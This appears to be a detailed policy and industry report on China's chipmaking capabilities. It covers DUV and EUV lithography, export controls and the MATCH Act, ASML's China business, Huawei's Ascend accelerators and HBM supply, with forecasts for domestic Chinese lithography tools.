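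SMIC might be able to make another generation of chips with DUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that it could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly equal to TSMC's first 5-nanometre process. It would have to make the transistors' surroundings more compact and probably use quadruple patterning on a second wiring layer, and perhaps a third. They think each change is plausible on its own, but that the combination would make this step harder than the last. A later generation could reach about 164 million by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which would require several new and difficult processes.

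Chinese engineers have considered more extreme methods; research presented in 2023 looked at using six masks for a single layer, according to SemiWiki. Such methods could produce a few impressive chips but not large numbers of them. If lithography is the bottleneck, a factory that needs twice as many exposures per wafer and gets half the yield makes only a quarter as many good chips with the same machines.

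Predictions about DUV's limits have a poor record. The industry once expected 193-nanometre light to fail at the 45-nanometre generation, several generations before the ones it prints today. But the companies with EUV are also advancing. SemiAnalysis reports that, for a future process, Intel compared one High-NA exposure with an existing method that uses three ordinary EUV exposures and more than 40 process steps in total. SMIC would have to make equally fine features with DUV light, whose best single exposure is nearly six times coarser.

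## What do the export controls on chipmaking tools forbid?

The controls keep EUV machines and ASML's best immersion DUV machines out of China, and they stop American companies from supplying or repairing tools in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. But Chinese chipmakers can still get some older immersion machines, and ASML's engineers service the machines already installed. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would block most of the remaining sales and require a licence for repairs. As of 5 December 2026, it is close to passing but not yet law.

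### How the rules grew

The first refusal came in 2019, after ASML had agreed its first sale of an EUV machine to China and needed an export licence from the Dutch government. Under heavy American pressure, the government blocked the delivery at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch have kept EUV machines out of China ever since.

Washington had to press the Dutch because it could not block the sale itself. American export law covers goods made in the United States, as well as foreign goods if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, normally 25 per cent for sales to China. A $150 million machine with $30 million of such parts would be at 20 per cent, so the law would not cover it. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by amuse on X, says that ASML's machine fell below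 the threshold. Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, therefore took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the licence lapsed.

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a general set of rules for China. BIS justified them mainly on military grounds, arguing that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make faster and more accurate military decisions. It also cited human rights abuses.

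Some of the 2022 rules barred American companies from selling particular tools anywhere in China without a licence. A broader rule required suppliers to get a licence before sending almost any American item, including ordinary spare parts, to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. BIS defined advanced chips as processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre class and below, working memory with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with 128 layers or more.

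BIS also required US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping such a factory make advanced chips, even if every machine and part involved was foreign. An American engineer working for ASML could no longer repair a Dutch machine at the factory without a licence, but a Dutch or Chinese colleague could.

Japan and the Netherlands followed with their own controls in 2023. Japan's rules took effect in July and covered 23 types of equipment. The Dutch rules took effect in September and required a licence for the NXT:2000i, an immersion DUV machine, and for all later models. Neither government named China as the target.

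That left two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023, BIS cut the permitted share of American content to zero for these machines when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. ASML then needed American permission to sell those factories a machine with even one controlled American part. In September 2024, the Dutch government updated its own rules and took over the licensing of both models, as amuse on X describes.

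The last big update to the American controls came in December 2024. BIS added 24 types of tool, restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and put 140 more companies and sites, many of them Chinese toolmakers, on the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell American goods to anyone on that list.

The same update applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools. This rule can extend American law to foreign products made with American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment depends on them. Washington had used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It applies very broadly to chipmaking tools because they are full of chips, and nearly every chipmaker uses American design software or tools. But BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had controls of their own, so the rule mainly affected tools made in places such as Singapore,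 Malaysia and South Korea.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that BIS updated the controls every year from 2022 to 2024 but has made no substantive change to the tool rules since. In September 2025 it did extend the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list, which would have stopped a listed chipmaker from buying tools through a subsidiary. Within weeks, Donald Trump agreed to suspend that rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The Dutch went slightly further in April 2025, when they began to require licences for more measuring and inspection equipment. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres covers access to finished chips and does not change the tool controls.

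### What still gets through

Older immersion machines are the largest gap in the controls. They use the same light and have the same aperture as the newest ones, so they can print equally fine lines. Their main disadvantages are lower speed and a larger overlay error, which is how far one layer is out of line with the layer below. The larger error makes multiple patterning harder but not impossible.

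A Chinese company can also have a legitimate reason to buy one of these tools. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The controls let a factory making these chips buy tools that an advanced factory cannot. Once a machine is in the country, however, outsiders can't easily check which wafers go through it or whether the owner has moved it to another building.

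Chinese companies have also had plenty of warning before each new rule. The Dutch announced theirs in March 2023, six months before it took effect. AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025) cites a finding by the House of Representatives' committee on China that the country bought 26 per cent of ASML's immersion DUV machines in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2024. Some of these purchases were ordinary expansion, but few companies would have wanted so many so quickly if they had expected to be able to buy them later.

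The committee found that the five largest toolmakers (ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) made $38 billion of sales to China in 2024. Five Chinese companies that Washington had restricted over military ties were among each toolmaker's top 30 customers between 2022 and 2024. The American firms could make such sales legally because many restrictions apply only to certain tools or factories.

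The allies differ most clearly on servicing. ChinaTalk reports that the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service tools in China's advanced factories, while the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron may. They may service even machines that their governments would no longer allow them to sell there. A ban on new sales therefore does little to reduce the capacity China already has.

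ChinaTalk adds that this servicing can bring in up to a quarter of a company's income. That cannot be right for ASML, because China accounts for only about a fifth of its total business. IO+ estimates that ASML has $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue at risk in China, out of total sales there of up to $9 billion.

Foreign parts are another gap in the controls. Chinese toolmakers can do without foreign machines if they can import the parts that are hardest to make and build the rest themselves. These include the power generators that create the plasma for etching, the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer flat, and the lasers and optics for lithography. American suppliers face tight limits on selling such parts to Chinese toolmakers, but Japanese or European suppliers may not. The parts are small and have many uses, so customs officers will find them harder to track than a lithography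 machine that fills several containers.

### ASML's sales and machines in China

China's share of ASML's business rose steeply and then fell. Chinese companies accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's total sales in 2025. China's share of revenue was 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, and ASML expects about 20 per cent for the whole year.

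The figures for 2022 and 2024 cover machines only, whereas the later ones include servicing, so the fall from 40 to 29.1 per cent is partly a change of measure. The fall since 2025 is real, but it is a fall in China's share of ASML's sales. If ASML's total sales grew by a fifth in 2026, a drop in share from 29.1 to 20 per cent would mean that sales to China shrank by about 18 per cent, compared with 31 per cent if total sales stayed flat. The controls barely changed over this period, so it is likelier that the share fell because Chinese factories had already bought heavily and ASML was selling more elsewhere.

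Published counts of ASML's machines in China range from "more than 300" to about 1,400 because they cover different machines. The larger figure appears to include every ASML lithography and measuring machine in the country, however old. IO+'s figure of more than 300 covers the kind of DUV machines that Chinese companies rushed to buy after losing access to EUV. Hindustan Times gives at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

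Both articles refer to DUV machines without specifying the type, but the prices suggest these are immersion models. IO+ reports that Chinese companies spent over $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026. If the stock grew by about 170 machines in that time, the average price was roughly $76 million, which is normal for an immersion machine and several times the price of most dry ones. For making AI chips, 340 is the more useful number, though many of those machines are in factories that make only ordinary chips.

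### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in the House and Senate in April 2026. It would give allied countries a deadline to adopt controls equivalent to American ones. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on their companies.

The bill's sponsors give the same military reason as BIS did in 2022, with more emphasis on AI. They also want to protect American toolmakers, which have lost Chinese business to foreign rivals that face looser rules. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that without these machines China cannot make its own advanced chips and probably will not be able to for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026).

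The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It did so only after Michael Baumgartner, the Republican who had introduced the bill, replaced its text with a milder version. The table compares the original, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), with the replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

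| Provision | Original, 2 April | Replacement, 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences to sell listed tools in China | refused | refused unless there is a strong reason |
| Licences to service machines | refused | required, but not automatically refused |
| Immersion DUV machines | all | all, described by technical category |
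| Cryogenic etching tools | listed | no longer listed |
| Chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Expiry | after five years | after five years |

YMTC is China's largest maker of flash memory, and Hua Hong is China's second-largest foundry. The replacement text would still cover Huawei's and Hua Hong's factories if they made advanced chips. It would also cover every Chinese maker of chipmaking tools, and that would close much of the gap for parts.

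The 150-day deadline that many articles mention comes from the original House bill and the Senate's version. The Senate's text, as published by the U.S. Congress, is also more conciliatory. It describes a diplomatic agreement, with incentives for allies, as the best way to align the controls.

Both House texts of the bill expire after five years. Until then, no later president could undo the controls alone, which is why ChinaTalk presents them as nearly permanent. A president could still loosen them in practice by approving licences, though under the replacement text officials would start from a presumption of refusal.

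### Does it still cover every immersion machine?

Reports on the amended bill differ on this point because of its wording. The original bill covered all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The amended bill drops that phrase and instead refers to entry 3B993.f.1 in the American control list, but excludes one of the entry's conditions.

That entry covers DUV machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less and whose overlay error falls within a certain range. The excluded condition appears to be the one on overlay. Without it, the entry describes any immersion machine, since dry machines cannot print that finely. The two versions therefore seem to cover the same machines. Freifeld, who saw the new draft for Reuters in April, likewise reported that it kept a countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines.

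Factories that foreign companies already own in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, are exempt. Dry DUV machines are not on the bill's minimum list, so ASML could probably still sell them to factories making ordinary chips. Officials could add other tools after a yearly review if they found that no Chinese company made anything comparable in large numbers. China already makes some dry lithography machines, so adding dry DUV machines would be harder to justify.

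The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The House text would have that effect only if officials used nearly all of their discretion against the company. But ASML would lose its sales of immersion machines, which are its most valuable sales to China.

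### How American law would reach a Dutch machine

The replacement text would drop the 25 per cent threshold and let Washington claim authority over foreign tools with any controlled American content. It would also cover any tool containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, which in practice means almost any modern machine.

If the Dutch challenged the US claim over finished machines, US officials could restrict parts instead. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for DUV machines in California. The Commerce Department could let Cymer ship them to the Netherlands only if ASML did not put them into machines for China. This would be easier to enforce because the light sources leave from an American port. Officials could also end the exemptions that the Netherlands and Japan have had since December 2024.

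A company that defied the rules could face fines, the seizure of assets and the loss of American technology, according to ChinaTalk. ASML could hardly operate without its American suppliers. Penalizing it would also hurt the United States, because Intel and other American chipmakers have no other source of EUV machines.

The text defines servicing to include installation, repair, software updates, training, remote diagnosis and even advice on adjusting a process. Servicing any tool under American jurisdiction at SMIC's advanced factories would require a licence. For immersion machines, the requirement would apply throughout China except at foreign-owned factories, so ASML would need a licence to repair even a machine used to make chips for washing machines.

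The text is unclear about how readily officials should grant such permission. Freifeld reported that the new version dropped the policy of denial for servicing, and the main provisions are consistent with that. But a later clause calls for officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and it comes just after a clause that sets a presumption of denial for exports. The phrase could mean that the United States and its allies should apply the same standard, or that they should treat servicing as strictly as exports. A regulator who wanted to be strict could rely on the second reading.

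The House version of the bill would give Chinese factories 300 days to prepare, if officials granted the full extension. At the average rate of the past two years or so, the factories could buy roughly $5 billion of DUV machines in that time, if ASML could make them and the Dutch government granted the licences. Before granting an extension, officials would have to tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

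### The Dutch refusal

The Dutch government could avoid American jurisdiction by adopting equivalent rules. It has refused to adopt them under threat, mainly because it wants to decide its own export policy. Sjoerdsma was visibly irritated after talks in Washington in June (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the government formally rejected the bill over sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It told Politico that reaching into ASML's business in this way was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

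On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was trying to block the bill. Saying so in Beijing probably hurt his case with the bill's supporters in Congress, who already think the Dutch put trade with China ahead of security.

Other European governments have since taken the Dutch side. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg, quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said European controls had "no leakage". Even if he is right, that does not answer the main American complaint, which is about machines and repairs that the Dutch rules allow.

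The French trade minister said that all the EU's instruments remained available but that Paris would not react impulsively. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has been similarly vague about retaliation. In early December he announced that his cabinet had written to Congress, as the lower house of the Dutch parliament had already done. According to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*, he called the bill unnecessary given existing rules and agreements. He would not say whether he might use ASML's importance to American chipmakers as leverage, but he ruled nothing out.

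ASML could also face conflicting legal obligations. IO+ reports that in 2026 China adopted decrees under which foreign companies risk heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. If ASML had promised to maintain a machine for ten years and the US government refused it a licence to do so, the company would have to break either American or Chinese rules.

### The bill in December 2026

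Supporters have attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill because Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century. In June, Baumgartner offered his text as an amendment to the House version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 240-day deadline and the clause on DUV machines. Senators prepared their own version with a 150-day deadline.

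Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed in early December to attach the MATCH Act along with two bills on AI chips. Leaders of both houses had already approved, so his agreement removed the last obstacle to including the Act. Eastland's anonymous sources expected Congress to release the final text within days.

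They described the changes as minimal, apart from a softer rule on servicing. Companies would need American permission to service restricted tools, but Congress would not ban the work outright. This matches the House text, and Hindustan Times likewise gives the allies' deadline as eight months. Negotiators therefore seem to have mostly followed the House, but this can't be confirmed without the final text.

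Both houses still have to pass the defence bill, and Trump has to sign it. If he signed it in late December, the House deadline for allies would fall in late August 2027, or late October with the extension, and the Senate deadline would fall in late May. Jetten plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

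## How far has China come in making its own tools and chips?

Chinese companies can now supply much of the equipment for a factory that makes ordinary chips, but not the lithography machines that advanced chips require. One company has reportedly begun building about five immersion DUV machines a year. China also has an EUV prototype, though no public report describes a working chip from it. Huawei cannot make enough AI accelerators to meet demand, and the shortage of memory may be limiting its output more than SMIC's factories are.

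### The EUV prototype

In early 2025 a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine. Reuters revealed it that December, and Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* retells the Reuters investigation. Like ASML's machines, the prototype produces EUV light by firing lasers at molten tin. The engineers could not copy ASML's compact design, so to get more power they built a much larger machine that fills almost an entire factory floor.

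Huawei coordinates the project, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, were crucial to it. The team salvaged parts from old ASML machines, bought others through intermediaries, and used restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble parts while a camera films each desk. China would have to learn to make the foreign parts itself before it could build such machines in quantity.

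The main weakness is the optics, because Chinese institutes cannot yet match the mirrors that ZEISS makes for ASML. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Large-scale production could take much longer. ASML shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006, but TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips with EUV only in 2020 (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*).

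Several Chinese teams are also working on the light source alone. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) describes one led by Lin Nan, who worked at ASML until 2021. His design turns 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5 per cent, so he would need a laser 1.6 times as powerful to get the same amount of light. Using a different method, a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, a sixth of what ASML's production sources deliver.

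Two start-ups have shown weaker sources since then. In autumn 2026 Langdao Silex exhibited one with an output of 15 watts but did not switch it on. In *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, Tom's Hardware suspects that the company measured the light at the plasma, before the mirrors absorb much of it, and reports that a commercial version is three to five years away. The other start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November, according to the Russian news report *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). That is less than 3 per cent of the price of one ASML EUV machine.

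EUVIC's founder says its prototype can already help inspect chips for defects and develop photoresists. This could be useful even if the company never builds a light source strong enough for a factory. Chinese firms have barely started research on EUV resists, as Low and colleagues point out, and they need EUV light to test the resists.

None of these announcements is about a complete machine. In October Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Earlier in the year, senior figures from SMIC, NAURA and other Chinese companies wrote that China had made breakthroughs in EUV lasers, optics and the moving stages that hold the wafer. TrendForce reports that they considered combining these parts into one machine an unsolved problem.

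### The immersion DUV machine

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines and planned to produce about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A day later, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* named the company as Aishengna. Two state-owned shareholders back it, and it has taken in teams from the older lithography company SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first machines in 2026.

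Five machines is a small number to call "mass production", given that ASML delivers roughly 130 immersion systems in a typical year, by Tom's Hardware's count. Even if Aishengna delivers all 25 machines by the end of 2027, they will add only about 7 per cent to the 340 or more DUV machines that Chinese factories have already bought from ASML. Output in 2026 is so low because many critical parts come from Japan and the suppliers are late. Future Japanese export controls could cut off those parts altogether.

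Nobody outside the project knows how good the machines are. They can reportedly make 28-nanometre chips with single exposures and 7-nanometre chips with multiple patterning. Aishengna has not published their speed or overlay error. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour with an overlay error of 2.5 nanometres. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's earlier prototype, which SMIC began testing in 2025, to an ASML model from the late 2000s. Potkin's source said that Aishengna's machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan said that a handful of machines is little evidence of yield or of reliability over thousands of production runs.

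Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to use domestic lithography machines, and have bought ASML's whenever they could because those produce more good chips per day. Since the end of 2025, companies that add factory capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. A chipmaker could meet this quota with Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools and still import its lithography machines, so the quota may not guarantee customers for the new domestic machines, although Tom's Hardware thinks it does. A ban on imports or repairs would leave chipmakers with far fewer alternatives to Aishengna's machines.

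### Etching, deposition and the other tools

China is much stronger in the tools that add and remove material. The table draws on Tom's Hardware and on Pan and Goh's *China's Chipmaking Still Crippled by US Block of Dutch Lithography*.

| Company | Tools | Position |
|---|---|---|
| NAURA | Deposition, dry etching, heat treatment, cleaning | Fifth-largest toolmaker in the world by 2025 sales |
| AMEC | Mainly dry etching, increasingly deposition | Revenue grew by more than 30 per cent in 2025 |
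| SiCarrier | Etching, deposition, measurement, testing | Showed about 30 tools in March 2025; widely linked to Huawei |
| SMEE | Lithography | Most advanced product is a dry machine for 90-nanometre chips |

SMEE may be weaker than the table suggests. Tom's Hardware reports that its 90-nanometre machine is in mass production, but Low and colleagues find no sustained commercial sales of it. SMEE has had most of its success with machines for packaging finished chips, a business it spun off in 2025. It announced a 28-nanometre immersion machine in 2023, but no factory is known to have used one.

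China's semiconductor industry association says domestic companies supplied 35 per cent of the equipment Chinese factories bought in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. The share was above 40 per cent for etching and deposition, 25 per cent for measurement and 18 per cent for lithography. Most of the lithography tools were for older chips or packaging.

The overall figure may be too high. The trade group SEMI put China's total spending on wafer-making equipment in 2024 at $49.5 billion. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* put the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales to China that year at $38 billion. That figure includes servicing, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with a domestic share of perhaps a quarter to a third in 2024. A rise to 35 per cent in 2025 is possible, particularly since Chinese companies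 cut back on foreign tools that year after stockpiling them.

Chinese toolmakers' progress looks more modest worldwide. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that Chinese companies' share of the global market for deposition equipment rose from 2 per cent in 2019 to 7 per cent in 2024. They sell mostly to Chinese factories, many of which make older chips and can use less precise tools.

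AMEC wants to cover more than 60 per cent of high-end equipment categories within five years, partly by buying other companies, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). Offering a tool in a category is much easier than persuading an advanced factory to rely on it. In March 2026 the same industry leaders who wrote about EUV called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation. Aishengna's absorption of rival teams looks like an early result.

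### SMIC's capacity and yields

SMIC makes its advanced chips with its 7-nanometre-class processes and the denser N+3, all of which depend on imported ASML machines. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC is expanding plants in Beijing that make 7- and 14-nanometre chips.

SMIC does not publish its advanced capacity separately. It reported total capacity equivalent to about 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). That equals about 500,000 of the twelve-inch wafers on which SMIC makes advanced chips. Most of the total is for older types of chip.

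Huawei's accelerators take up very little of SMIC's capacity. If all 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects for 2026 were Ascend 950s, with two dies each, Huawei would need 3 million good dies. At 53 good dies per wafer, assuming 0.25 defects per square centimetre, that takes about 5,000 wafers a month, or 1 per cent of SMIC's total. Even if only a tenth of the dies worked, it would take less than 4 per cent. A rise of 100,000 wafers in SMIC's total capacity is therefore almost no evidence of a rise in AI chip production.

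SMIC also uses advanced wafers to make phone processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* explains that SMIC has devoted relatively little capacity to Ascend because phone processors are smaller, yield better and make more business sense, but adds that this allocation could change quickly.

Public evidence on SMIC's yields is poor. TrendForce (2025) repeats a claim, attributed to institutional investors, that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class wafers could cost up to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and yield as little as 33 per cent. On those worst-case figures, if TSMC's yield were twice SMIC's, each working SMIC chip would cost three times as much as a TSMC one.

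But a yield figure means little without the die size. If the 33 per cent is for a phone chip of 1 square centimetre, the simple yield formula predicts that only about 1 per cent of Ascend 950 dies made on the same process would work, too few for a viable product. If it is for the Ascend die, about 76 per cent of the phone chips would work. Huawei sells both kinds of product in large numbers, so SMIC's yields are probably closer to the second case, at least on the processes Huawei uses most.

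### Huawei's accelerators

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of its main product, the 910C. A news report reposted on SemiWiki describes a plan to double 910C output to 600,000 in 2026, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Even recent 910C output is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two.

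Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of its newer Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Reuters (2026). Mass production was due to start in April and full shipments in the second half of the year. Reuters also reported in April, in a story carried by WDEZ, that controls on chipmaking tools would keep output below demand. Huawei has since admitted that supply cannot keep up, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has raised the price of another version, the 950DT, by 60 per cent.

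ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* equates the 750,000 chips to about one week of American production, adjusted for quality. The comparison holds up. A 950PR does about half as many eight-bit calculations per second as an H100, so the batch equals about 375,000 H100s. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is 23 million H100 equivalents, or about 440,000 a week.

Huawei fares worse against Nvidia's newer chips. The table gives speeds in petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second) for four-bit calculations, a low-precision format that both companies support. The Ascend speeds come from Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA*, and the Nvidia figures are the company's own specifications.

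| Accelerator | Four-bit computation | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2 petaflops | 112–128 GB | 1.6 TB per second |
| Nvidia B200 | about 9 petaflops | 192 GB | 8 TB per second |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 35 petaflops in training | 288 GB | 22 TB per second |

In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the launch of its Ascend 960DT chip from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year and scheduled the 960PR for the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, and each generation is meant to roughly double the computing power of the last. If Huawei keeps to this plan, the 980 will deliver about 16 petaflops, less than half of what Nvidia's Rubin delivers in 2026.

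Huawei has responded by linking more chips together. It has shipped over 1,000 "supernodes", systems in which many accelerators work on one task, to more than 370 customers, according to *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* in The Indian Express. Good links let customers get more out of weak chips, but they don't increase the number of chips Huawei can make, and systems with more chips use more memory, which is scarce.

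Huawei also says that by 2031 it can match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process without EUV. Its method, LogicFolding, stacks layers of circuitry and shortens the paths between them. Huawei's Mate 90 Pro Max phone, released in October, has a chip that uses it. But Huawei has released no independent comparison with rivals' chips, and Jacobs points out in *Huawei says it can build 1.4nm chips without ASML's most advanced machines* that stacked layers trap heat. Stacking also saves less manufacturing work than the density figure suggests. Two layers fit twice as many transistors in the same area, but the factory still has to make both, and a fault in either can ruin the chip.

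### Why memory may be the tighter limit

SMIC could switch some wafers from phones to accelerators, but no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Foreign HBM obtained despite the American export ban can cost several times the normal price.

CXMT is the closest to filling the gap. It has sent samples of HBM3 to Huawei and of the newer HBM3E to several Chinese chip designers. In late October, it expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. About 20 to 30 per cent of its chips were usable, compared with about 70 per cent at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

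By a rough calculation, CXMT's low yield nearly triples the number of wafers it would need for HBM. Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which uses the 950PR, has 112 gigabytes of HBM, so 1.5 million such accelerators would need 168 million gigabytes. If a wafer holds 500 memory dies of 3 gigabytes each, and a quarter of them end up in working stacks, CXMT would need about 37,000 wafers a month, over seven times as many as SMIC would need for the processors. At SK Hynix's yield, CXMT would need about 13,000.

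CXMT has the wafer capacity to make HBM. Its three factories can process about 300,000 wafers a month, and those it is building or planning could take the total past 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. But ordinary memory is extremely profitable at the moment. CXMT's gross margin on its main business was 85 per cent in the first half of 2026, so it gives up a lot of profit on every wafer it uses for low-yield HBM.

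Stacking is another possible limit. A stacking plant in Shanghai is due by the end of 2026, with capacity for about 30,000 "units" a month. Under the same assumptions, it could supply about 1.2 million accelerators a year if a unit is a wafer, but fewer than 80,000 if a unit is a finished 24-gigabyte stack.

Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it. The price rises and CXMT's decision to start production with such poor yields suggest that Huawei's supply is still constrained, although Wccftech concludes that the in-house memory frees it from that problem. The memory in the 950PR is only half as fast as an H100's, so Huawei may have chosen a simpler design that it could get in larger quantities.

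The memory constraint, however, could ease faster than the lithography one. If CXMT raised its yield from 25 to 50 per cent, it would double its HBM output without any more machines.

### Forecasts for lithography

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when China will have its own advanced lithography machines, partly because they are predicting different things.

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
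|---|---|---|
| Beijing's target | no date reported | working chips by 2028 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | fully domestic by 2030 | pre-commercial machine by 2030 |
| UBS | high-volume production in 2028–2031 | unlikely before about 2036 |
| Low and colleagues | large-scale 7-nanometre production in 2032–2038 | large-scale 5-nanometre production in 2037–2044 |

The UBS forecast comes from TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). It may be compatible with the later dates from Low and colleagues, because a factory could use many Chinese immersion machines for 28-nanometre chips years before the machines are precise enough for 7-nanometre ones. Patel's "pre-commercial" EUV machine is an undemanding milestone, because ASML had machines of that kind for 13 years before customers used EUV in commercial production.

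Low and colleagues assume that China will take about as long as ASML and its industry did. In one version, they take the 30 years between the first DUV research machine in 1988 and TSMC's 7-nanometre production in 2018 and add them to 2002, when SMEE was founded, to get 2032. In another, they treat Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as equal to ASML's 2007 machines and add the eight to 11 years ASML needed from there, to get 2033 to 2036. The same method puts large-scale Chinese EUV production in 2037 to 2039.

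The 30-year comparison probably makes China look too slow. Nobody wanted a 7-nanometre machine in 1995, so part of that time reflects the pace of the whole chip industry rather than the difficulty of lithography. Matching one machine to another avoids most of this problem, but it requires guessing how good a secret prototype is.

China could also beat ASML's pace because it knows which approach worked. For example, ASML tried xenon in its EUV light source before it settled on tin. Chinese teams also have former ASML staff, generous state funding and increasingly capable AI to help with software and simulation. But one missing component can delay the whole machine, and ASML could rely on suppliers that already led the world, such as ZEISS, and on TSMC, Intel and Samsung as testing partners. In photoresists, Chinese producers have less than 1 per cent of the market even for the DUV types that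 Low and colleagues examined.

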